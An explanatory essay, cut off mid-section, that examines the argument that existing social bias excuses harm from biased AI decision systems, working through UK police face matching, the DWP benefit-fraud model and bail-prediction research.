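# Do existing social biases justify accepting harm from AI systems that benefit others?

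## What does the argument say?

The argument is that the harm a biased artificial intelligence (AI) system does to some people is acceptable because society is already biased and the system benefits others. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or bail. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Many make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, or favour some groups outright, which computer scientists call algorithmic bias.

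In its simplest form, the argument is logically invalid. In *Observation of Bias*, a post on the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Robin Hill reduces the many variants she has met to two premises and a conclusion: AI systems show bias; people show bias; therefore we should use AI systems. Hill then replaces the conclusion with "Therefore we should use people", which doesn't follow from the premises either. The first conclusion needs a further premise, and Hill offers two candidates. One is that AI systems reach fewer biased conclusions than people do, and the other is that developers could free the systems of bias if they worked at it for a while. She regards neither as established. Her own preference for people also needs further premises, so she adds that AI systems do not recognise their own bias and that people sometimes recognise theirs, late and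 "painfully".

Sendhil Mullainathan, a professor at the University of Chicago, reached the opposite conclusion about which bias is easier to catch. "Discrimination by algorithm can be more readily discovered and more easily fixed", he said, and Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) quoted this as the prevailing view. The two views are closer than they look, because a person still has to recognise a program's bias before fixing it.

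With the gaps filled in, the argument has six steps:

1. People and institutions already make biased decisions, and some groups suffer for it.
2. An AI system that replaces or assists them harms some people through biased errors of its own.
3. The system benefits other people, compared with the decisions people made before it.
4. The harm in step 2 stands in some excusing relation to the bias in step 1 or the benefit in step 3.
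5. Harm that stands in that relation is acceptable.
6. So the harm is acceptable, and its users may go on using the system.

Critics will accept the first three steps for many systems. The argument leaves step 4 open, and defenders complete it in at least four ways: the system is no worse than people, it only reflects society, it does more good than harm overall, or it helps some people and leaves the rest as they were. Step 5 is a moral claim that defenders tend to leave unstated.

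### How a system acquires a bias

Suppose a medical school wants software to sort its applications. Developers give the program past applications and the school's decision on each. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible, then uses the same numbers to score new applicants. If the staff marked women down, a program that closely matches their decisions will too. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school where this happened in the 1980s. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their choices. Deleting the entry for sex or ethnicity is a weak remedy, because other entries, such as a postcode, can carry much of the same information.

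Some computer scientists dispute this description. Pedro Domingos wrote in 2020 of algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias", arguing that a formula such as *y = ax + b* contains nothing about race or sex. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, a post on his blog Statistical Modeling, that if *x* is biased then *ax + b* will be too. If prejudice has lowered one group's recorded scores by *d* points, the formula yields *a(x − d) + b*, which is *ad* points too low, so the error grows if *a* is greater than one. Correcting the input first would fix the output, but Gelman points out that people usually don't know how large the bias is.

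Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, distinguish two kinds of bad data. In sampling bias, the records do not represent the population, as when a face-recognition program has seen only light-skinned faces. In systemic bias, the records accurately describe an unjust world, so the most accurate model risks perpetuating the injustice. Raicu observes in *On Biased Humans and Algorithms* that arrest records, for example, reflect a society's choices about policing and about which drugs to criminalise, even when clerks enter them carefully. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that better sampling can correct sampling bias but not social bias. This matters for Hill's second candidate premise. Repairing face recognition with more varied photographs is evidence that developers can fix sampling bias, but much weaker evidence that they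 can fix a program trained on decades of prejudiced decisions.

### Measuring who gains and who loses

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, and it may or may not be unjust. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard measures often flag disparities in small groups that are only statistical noise, and that other disparities arise because group membership correlates with something relevant to the decision. But he also stresses that a system can be highly accurate on average and still systematically discriminate against a subgroup.

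A system can wrongly flag someone (a false positive) or miss someone it should have flagged (a false negative). COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to predict reoffending, became notorious for disparities in both errors. As Zuiderveen Borgesius reports, a 2016 investigation by Angwin and colleagues found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend (false positives). It also found that white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to get a lower-risk label and then commit other crimes (false negatives). Which error is more harmful depends on the setting. A false positive in a courtroom can lead to someone losing their freedom, whereas in disease screening false negatives are usually more harmful.

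In a hypothetical screening programme, a disease has 1,000 cases in group A and 200 in group B. Doctors miss 20% of the cases in A and 30% of those in B, or 260 cases in total. A hospital considers three versions of an AI tool. Each misses only 10% of the cases in A, but their miss rates in B differ. The example leaves out false positives to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Who screens | Missed in A (of 1,000) | Missed in B (of 200) | Missed in all | Gap in miss rates |
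|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 200 (20%) | 60 (30%) | 260 | 10 points |
| Tool, version 1 | 100 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 160 | 20 points |
| Tool, version 2 | 100 (10%) | 80 (40%) | 180 | 30 points |
| Tool, version 3 | 100 (10%) | 50 (25%) | 150 | 15 points |

Every version of the tool lowers the total number of missed cases and widens the gap between the groups. But group B fares the same as before under version 1, worse under version 2 and better under version 3, so neither the total nor the gap shows whether B is better or worse off. The total is an especially poor guide because A has five times as many cases as B. With A's misses down to 100, a tool could miss 159 of B's 200 cases, nearly 80%, and the total would still be lower than the doctors' 260.

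Even the statement that B "fares the same" under version 1 is about the rate of missed cases. The 60 people the tool misses may include some whom a doctor would have caught.

All these comparisons judge the tool against the doctors. They use the status quo baseline, which means judging a system against the way people made decisions before it. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) supports this baseline by noting that an algorithm whose output violates some measure of fairness need not lead to worse outcomes than deciding without the algorithm. Zuiderveen Borgesius names the alternative baseline, hypothetical decisions in an ideal world without discrimination. All three versions of the tool, and the doctors too, may fall short of that baseline.

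How readily people compare AI with the status quo seems to depend partly on how the arguments are presented. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) describes an experiment that randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different opinion pieces, one of which conceded that algorithmic bias exists but suggested that the human alternatives might be more biased. Presenting arguments in mathematical terms made readers more likely to look into the status quo when the arguments were favourable to algorithms, and less likely when they were unfavourable.

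Residual harm is the harm a system still does after its makers and users have taken the measures they plan to take. If the hospital settles on version 3 and plans no further work, the residual harm is 150 missed cases, and a patient in B is two and a half times as likely as a patient in A to be one of them.

### The premise behind each version

The most familiar version of the argument is that the system is no worse than the people it replaces. Alex Miller made this argument early, in the 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article *Want Less-Biased Decisions? Use Algorithms*. He complained that critics "rarely ask how well the systems they analyze would operate without algorithms". David Moschella of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, made the same point in ITIF's *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?* (2022). He compared AI to a camper who meets a bear and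 has to outrun only the other camper, since AI has only to "outrun the available alternatives". Moschella concedes that a system trained on biased data will be biased.

People still make this argument. In Recruiting News Network's *4 myths about AI in hiring debunked*, someone who builds hiring tools for a living writes that "the biggest source of bias in hiring is still humans". In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a comment on an article about AI judges, Downes (2026) calls humans "far more biased" than AI, then wonders whether human judges notice variations in a case that they could never put into words.

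One reply to Miller accepted that people decide badly but objected to his comparison. Organisations often install algorithms with no way to appeal, because they assume the output is accurate. Algorithms are also cheap to run, so one bias can affect far more cases than any single official handles. And comparing two flawed methods leaves out whether people and software together could do better than either. Miller had listed opacity and lack of accountability among the critics' worries, but he answered only the one about bias.

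Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, go further and doubt that human and AI decisions can be compared on the same scale. Software works with what people can quantify, so handing it a decision changes the decision, and the comparison becomes one of "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". This objection is serious for sentencing, where judges disagree about what the right answer is, but weaker in the screening example, where a patient either has the disease or does not.

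The no-worse version therefore assumes at step 4 that the system is no more biased than people, and at step 5 that the status quo is the right baseline. The step 4 premise also needs to specify for whom it holds, because version 2 of the tool is better than the doctors overall but worse for B.

The mirror version shifts the blame to the existing bias that the AI system copies. When the British medical school's program came to light, a medical journal noted that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Google similarly called its results "a reflection of content from across the web" in 2016, after image searches for "three black teenagers" returned many police mugshots while searches for "three white teenagers" returned happy children. Critics make the same observation. Castilla, in *AI is reinventing hiring — with the same old biases*, warns that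 hiring algorithms "will simply mirror the inequities and unfairness we have yet to correct", and he means it as a reason to ask hard questions before automating anything. To serve as a defence, the observation needs the further premise that whoever copies a wrong is not responsible for it. The copy must also be faithful. Version 1 of the tool keeps B's miss rate at the doctors' 30%, but version 2 raises it to 40%, so the hospital cannot say that version 2 only reflects what was already there.

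Other defenders appeal to the total benefit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a lecture, which appears as Blog of the APA's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), that using algorithms is likely to improve accuracy across a wide range of settings, though he does not claim that the improvement is large. In a later article, which Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) summarises, he notes that in the median study formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. The total becomes large when the population is large, since a difference of five percentage points across a million patients is 50,000 more correct judgements. Raicu similarly asks whether biased people can design biased algorithms "that still enhance human flourishing".

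This net-benefit version of the argument supports all three versions of the tool, including version 2, which finds 100 more cases in A and 20 fewer in B. It depends almost entirely on step 5, the premise that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. It doesn't need step 1, because the total is the same whether the doctors missed cases because of prejudice, tiredness or poor equipment. A defender who relies on the total therefore adds nothing to the case by pointing out that society was already biased.

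The last version of the argument claims less and is harder to reject. If some people gain and the rest are no worse off, nobody seems to have grounds for complaint. Version 2 of the tool clearly fails the test that nobody ends up worse off. Versions 1 and 3 pass if the test applies to groups, and version 3 also helps B. If the test applies to individuals, the miss rates alone can't show that either version passes, because a patient whose condition a doctor would have caught but the tool misses is worse off whatever the rate for her group. The argument needs the factual premise that nobody loses, and also the moral premise that a hospital that has halved the misses in A, and could do more for B, owes nothing further to the patients it still misses in B.

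## How have public bodies defended keeping systems they knew to be biased?

In two British cases, officials measured disparities in their own software, published the figures and kept using it. The police search a national database of photographs with face-matching software that suggests the wrong person more often when the face is Black or Asian. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, uses a model that flags some groups of claimants for fraud checks much more often than others. Officials gave written reasons in both cases, so readers can see which version of the argument they used and how well their own figures support it.

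### Face matching on the Police National Database

The Police National Database pools records from forces across the UK, including custody photographs of people police have detained. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's camera, can search these photographs for similar faces. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people as they walk past. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, supplies the software, from a company called Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software reports about 19 million searchable images and about 25,000 searches a month.

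The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the match threshold is the lowest score that counts as a possible match. Suppose a burglar's picture scores 0.87 against one custody photograph and 0.81 against another. The officer sees both people if the threshold is 0.80, only the first if it is 0.85, and neither if it is 0.90. A higher threshold removes false positives, because strangers seldom look that much alike. It also removes some true matches, especially when the picture is poor.

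The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) contains the official test results. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images balanced by ethnicity and sex, nearly all of them real custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, which let the laboratory measure how often the software found the true match. Anyone the software returned in the other 3,914 searches was a false positive, because the volunteer was not in the database.

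| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

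At a setting of 0.80, the lower of the two that the laboratory analysed most closely, searches for Black subjects produced false positives 5.5% of the time and searches for white subjects 0.04% of the time. Searches for women produced nearly all of the Black subjects' false positives, with a rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The false positive rate was also higher for people in their twenties, at 5.2%, than for those over 41, at 0.1%.

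At the stricter setting of 0.90, the false positives disappear, but the software finds only 83.0% of the true matches for Black men, compared with 90.5% for white men and 99.0% for Asian men. A missed match harms the victim rather than the suspect, so the stricter setting also has a disparity, but it harms different people.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many errors police encounter in a month. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, so it contains far more potential lookalikes. The test is much better evidence of which groups the software misidentifies most often.

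A false positive harms whoever the software wrongly puts on the list, not the person in the submitted picture. That can only be someone whose photograph the police already hold, including people who were detained but never convicted. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if the submitted pictures had the same ethnic and gender mix as recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the people wrongly ranked first, compared with about 1% of the arrests. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with about 7% of the arrests, and White men 29%, compared with 69%.

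The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears on the lists more than the software's own bias does. If police already investigate some groups too readily, the software's errors add to that bias. In that case, the claim in step 1 that existing decisions are biased is a reason to expect more harm from the software.

#### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

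Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*. They learned of it in September 2024, from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

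According to the council's documents, the reason was that the higher threshold had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces said that "a once effective tactic" now returned results of limited benefit.

How much the forces lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. The 56% and 14% are the shares of searches that returned somebody, whether or not it was the right person. In the laboratory, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven true matches in every hundred. If police searches behaved the same way, most of the lost leads were false and would have gone nowhere. But camera stills tend to be worse than the laboratory's pictures and to score lower, so the change may have removed many true matches too. To find out, the council would have needed to count the identifications that investigators later confirmed at each setting.

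The searches benefit victims and the people an attacker might have hurt next. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifications typically took minutes with retrospective facial recognition and about fourteen days without it. It also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Officers ran facial recognition on camera footage, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He later received a life sentence.

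But these examples compare using facial recognition with not using it, while the council was choosing between two settings of the same software. To defend the lower threshold, it needed to know what the extra matches contributed. Cases where the software would have found the attacker at either setting don't support choosing the lower one.

Pete Fussey, a professor who previously reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He also pointed out that wrong matches use up police time, which reduces the benefit the forces had cited.

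The council used the net-benefit version of the argument. It weighed the effect on investigations against the effect on the groups with more false positives, and gave priority to investigations. In its stated reason, the council did not compare the system's bias with the prejudices of human detectives. That comparison would not have helped, because detectives would review the results at either threshold.

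The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. In its summary, however, the Home Office reports that the system finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is around 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the system finds only 97.4%. The difference matters because the false positive rate for Black women rises from 9.9% at 0.80 to 38.5% at 0.75.

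#### Whether officers catch the errors

The Home Office's main public defence was that trained officers look at every possible match, a second officer reviews any match the first one confirms, and investigators always look for other evidence before acting. On this account, the software's results are intelligence, meaning leads to follow up, and never evidence. The Home Office was denying step 2 of the argument, that the system's errors harm people, whereas the council had excused the harm.

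This defence had some support. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. But nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. Human review is also likely to be weakest when the software is wrong, because the software picks the most similar faces from millions, so a wrong match usually shows somebody who closely resembles the suspect.

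The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine the safeguards, and the inspectors published their findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s account, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors confirmed that the software is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

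The inspectors also found officers submitting blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and forces keeping custody photographs that they should have deleted. Keeping those photographs exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, notes in its account of the inspection that forces did not always log their searches. Without a record, a person who becomes a suspect through a search may never find out why.

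Jasleen Chaggar of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch said it was "alarming" that leads were being confused with evidence, and that this greatly increased the risk of police arresting innocent people. Fussey said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of such systems, and that the inspectors had found investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, replied that the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

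The inspectors' findings show that the Home Office was wrong to say that investigators always seek corroboration. Its claim that the software's bias would not reach the public depended on their always doing so. The findings don't show that human checks usually fail, because the inspectors described failings by some investigators and Bot Mutiny's account gives no count of wrongful arrests.

Meanwhile, police have been running more searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the same inspectorate urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the technology and to search for every suspect's image before closing an investigation. It puts the 2024 total at more than 250,000 searches. CaraComp gives the inspectors' figure for the year to March 2026 as 291,341, with 74% returning at least one possible match. That share is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold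 of 2024, so that threshold was almost certainly not in force.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only about a week before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular dealings with the Home Office and the police. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance* reported that other oversight bodies said policing could not "be left to mark its own homework". In 2024, the people who stood to gain leads had persuaded the council, their own coordinating body, to accept the extra errors, and the ICO did not know about the decision.

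#### The replacement

Police are not yet using the replacement. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm made by Idemia and planned to test it in operation early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November 2026, says that forces will be able to roll it out "from next year", which means 2027 at the earliest. In the same announcement, the Home Office promises an independent watchdog and a requirement to test police technology for bias.

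The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the new algorithm found every true match and returned no false positives for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. The laboratory used the same volunteers and pictures as before, so the new algorithm can be fairly compared with the old software, which it improved on. Outside that range, disparities returned. At a threshold high enough to lower the overall share of true matches found to 95%, the algorithm found 97.4% of them for Asian subjects and 92.5% for Black subjects.

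The Home Office describes the new algorithm as "without bias", but this is true only at certain settings and with good pictures. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia test, lets the police decide on later changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy". If blurred camera stills score too low and forces again complain about lost leads, the police will face the same choice as in 2024. But the laboratory's results suggest that the choice will be less harmful this time, because at a threshold loose enough to give 5% false positives overall, the only significant differences were between age groups.

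Better software was also available earlier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were running a version from 2020, which Cognitec had since updated several times. Cognitec said the updates had greatly reduced the bias. In separate American tests of its algorithms, the false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between the versions it submitted in 2018 and 2024. With an update, the police might have kept more of their leads with fewer wrong matches. Defenders of the argument cannot answer this objection unless they can show why an update was impractical.

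### The model that flags benefit claims

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants wait several weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay later. Fraudsters have invented details to get this money quickly, so the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score each request for fraud risk. An official reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to pay.

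DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses whether the model is fair, covering April 2024 to March 2025. The department paid 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion, and estimated that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million. It says the model has helped to cut fraud and error by more than half.

The assessment measures how often the model flags a group's requests as high risk and how often those flags prove right. A flag counts as right if an official refused the payment, even if the official was wrong to refuse an honest claimant. The department reports both measures as ratios to a comparison group, so a ratio of 2 on the first measure means the model flags the group twice as often. It treats ratios below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable.

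When the model flags a group more often and those flags are also right more often, the department concludes that the model is finding real fraud. When the extra flags are no more likely to be right, the department treats this as a reason to investigate. The first two columns of ratios below are the department's. The last column is a hypothetical example in which the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests in each comparison group and 20 of those flags are right.

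| Group | How often flagged | How often flags prove right | Wrong flags per 10,000 requests (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 (comparison) | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 127 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 85 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 112 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 248 |
| UK nationals (comparison) | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 183 |
| Single claimants (comparison) | 1 | 1 | 80 |
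| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 79 |

The model overestimates risk for claimants aged 55 to 65. It flags them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags are correct only slightly more than half as often. Claimants aged 66 and over are flagged 49 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags are correct less than a quarter as often. However, they make up only 0.1% of the data, and the department warns against reading much into their figures.

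Non-UK nationals are a harder case. The main text of the assessment states in one place that flags on them are right as often as flags on UK nationals, and in another that they are right less often. The ratio between the two rates is 0.97, which is not significantly different from 1, so the first statement is accurate. But a request from a non-UK national is still at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from a UK national, because the model flags a much larger share of their requests and roughly the same share of those flags are wrong. The burden on honest claimants can therefore be very unequal even when flags are equally accurate for both groups.

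The department's test can also miss a problem. The department called the results for couples a "good" outcome because both of their ratios are below 1. But flags on couples are correct only a quarter as often as flags on single claimants, which suggests that the model overestimates couples' risk as well. In the illustration, couples get about as many wrong flags as single claimants, even though the model flags them less.

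#### Why the department kept it

The department concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model, with minimal concerns about discrimination. It gave four reasons: an official always makes the decision; some of the statistical results were good, and retraining the model should improve the others; honest claimants suffer little delay; and the model is about three times as effective as picking requests at random. "Proportionate" is also a term in the legal test for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but most of the department's reasons are practical.

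Human review looks better designed here than in the police case. Officials receive a mix of high-risk requests and randomly chosen low-risk ones, without risk scores, and aren't told which ones the model flagged, so they can't defer to the flag. This protects honest claimants from being refused because of the model's assessment, but it doesn't reduce how often the model sends them for review.

The evidence on delay is limited. The median payment arrived the same day for requests that no fraud control had flagged, and one day later for requests that the model flagged and an official then approved. Half of the people in the flagged group therefore waited a day or less, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and some people asking for an advance have no other money for food or rent. The figure also excludes honest claimants whom an official wrongly refused. They can apply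 again, but the department has no measure of how many there are.

The department measured only age among the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the others, such as ethnicity and disability, and too few of those the model flagged had answered to meet the department's 70% minimum. The department did compare people who had reported an illness with those who had not, but warned that this was not a substitute for measuring disability. It also treated nationality as unprotected, although section 9 of the Act includes nationality in its definition of race. The ratio of 2.27 is therefore more relevant to racial discrimination than the department acknowledged.

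The finding of "minimal" concern rests on very little evidence about most of the groups the law protects. It also rests on results for age, and the department acknowledged that the model was not working as effectively as it would expect for some age groups. The department promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis, but kept the existing version running in the meantime.

The department used the net-benefit version of the argument, though its remark that disparities may arise because fraud risk is uneven partly reflects the mirror version. Taxpayers gain when it prevents fraud, and most honest claimants gain because it can pay them at once without checking everybody. Older claimants, non-UK nationals and, to a lesser degree, those under 25 are more exposed to error.

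Defenders of AI systems normally compare them with biased people, but the department compared its model with random selection, which flags every group at the same rate. By that comparison, the model creates the disparity in who gets checked, so nobody can excuse it by citing an existing bias. If officials carried out the same number of checks at random, claimants aged 55 to 65 would face fewer of them.

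The department could have made a good reply to this but did not. Random selection would need about 2.9 times as many checks to catch as much fraud. No age group is flagged less often than people aged 35 to 44, so claimants aged 55 to 65, who are flagged at 2.8 times that group's rate, are flagged at most 2.8 times as often as the average claimant. They would therefore face more checks under a random system that caught the same amount of fraud. So would non-UK nationals, whose rate is at most 2.27 times the average. On that comparison, only the small group aged 66 and over is clearly worse off with the model, and every other group in the table is better off.

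The reply is a strong answer to anyone who would replace the model with random checks and expect the same savings, but a much weaker one to someone who wants a better model, because the department expected retraining to reduce the disparities. The department also can't make the same calculation by ethnicity, sex or disability until it knows how often the model flags each group.

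## Are AI systems less biased than the people they replace?

Neither the police nor the Department for Work and Pensions checked whether their software was less biased than staff working without it. The no-worse version of the argument depends on that comparison, and some of the most careful research on it concerns bail decisions by American judges. Researchers have good evidence that a well-built program predicts more accurately than most judges, but much weaker evidence that courts and public offices become less biased after adopting one.

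### The New York bail study

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail while the case goes on. In New York, the law lets the judge consider only whether the defendant is likely to return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested how well judges predict this and whether a machine-learning program could do better.

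Their data, described in detail in the study's 2017 working-paper version, covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers used some of these records to train the program to estimate a defendant's risk of missing a court date. Its inputs were facts the judge also had, such as the charge and the criminal record, and did not include race or ethnicity. The researchers then used other records to simulate a policy of jailing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest.

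At the judges' own jailing rate, this policy would have cut crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it would have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the New York results, "crime" means missing a court date, but the same ranking would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%. Applied to 1,000 defendants, the working paper's figures come to roughly this:

| Who decides | Jailed | Released and then missed court |
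|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Program, jailing as many people | 264 | 85 |
| Program, allowing as many missed court dates | 154 | 113 |

Judges had the most trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants the program ranked as most likely to miss court, and 56% of those released missed it.

Nobody observed how jailed defendants would have behaved if a judge had released them, so the simulation has to make an assumption. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the records show outcomes only for the people whom earlier decision-makers selected. The simplest solution is to assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have seen something that the records leave out. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, judges jail every young defendant who has a gang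 tattoo. Outcomes are then known only for young defendants without tattoos, so the simulation will underestimate the danger of releasing young defendants as a group.

The researchers could partly avoid this problem because cases reach New York judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, so they had records of how these people behaved and didn't have to guess how jailed people would have behaved. Then they removed people from this group in order of the program's predicted risk, as if a stricter judge had jailed them, and compared the result with stricter judges' actual results. The stricter judges jailed 13 more defendants in every hundred and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing the same number in the program's order would have reduced them by 32.9%.

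The full simulation does need such guesses, so the researchers also calculated a worst case, in which everybody the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court. Even then, missed court dates would fall by about 14% at the same jailing rate, or jailing would fall by about 19% with no more missed court dates. The judges' private knowledge therefore can't account for all of the program's advantage.

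The published study reports that a city could have these gains while also reducing racial disparities, but the disparities fell only when the researchers added a rule limiting the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. Missed court dates still fell under that rule. Without it, at the judges' jailing rate, 90.1% of the people the program jailed were from racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed. The researchers regard this difference as very small given the size of their test. A court that installed the program without the rule would therefore have been about as unequal as before.

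Minority defendants could still have gained a great deal if the city had used the program to jail fewer people. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed about 235 minority defendants. Using the program, the city would have jailed only 154 people in total, so the number of minority defendants jailed would have fallen by at least a third, whatever their share of the total.

Much of the judges' disadvantage came from inconsistency. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to imitate the judges, and found that following its predictions would have produced better results than the judges' own decisions, with roughly half the gain of the program that predicted missed court dates. The imitation averages out the effects of a judge's mood on the day or reaction to a defendant's appearance, but it keeps any prejudice that regularly affects the judges' decisions. A large part of the case for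 the program would therefore stand even if judges had no prejudice, and the study does not prove that judges are more biased than the program.

Later research supports the finding on accuracy. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a study in which Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms with ordinary people instead of judges. People were about as accurate as algorithms when they learned straight after each guess whether they had been right. Algorithms did better on three other sets of records, and their lead was especially large when people got no immediate feedback. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, since a defendant who misses a court date does so long after the decision.

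### Judges with a score in front of them

In the New York simulation, the program made the final decision. Courts normally give judges a risk score as advice, and the outcome depends on the judges.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved alone at the same release rate. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

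But 10% of the judges beat the algorithm on both fairness and accuracy. When the researchers surveyed the judges, the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better ones paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money, and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Whether the algorithm is better than a person therefore depends on the judge. It outperformed most of the judges in this city, but a defendant who came before one of the best would have been worse off with the algorithm alone.

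In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) examined whether decisions improved after courts adopted a score, a question the override study could not answer. In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed for people eligible for scoring with how they changed for offenders who were not.

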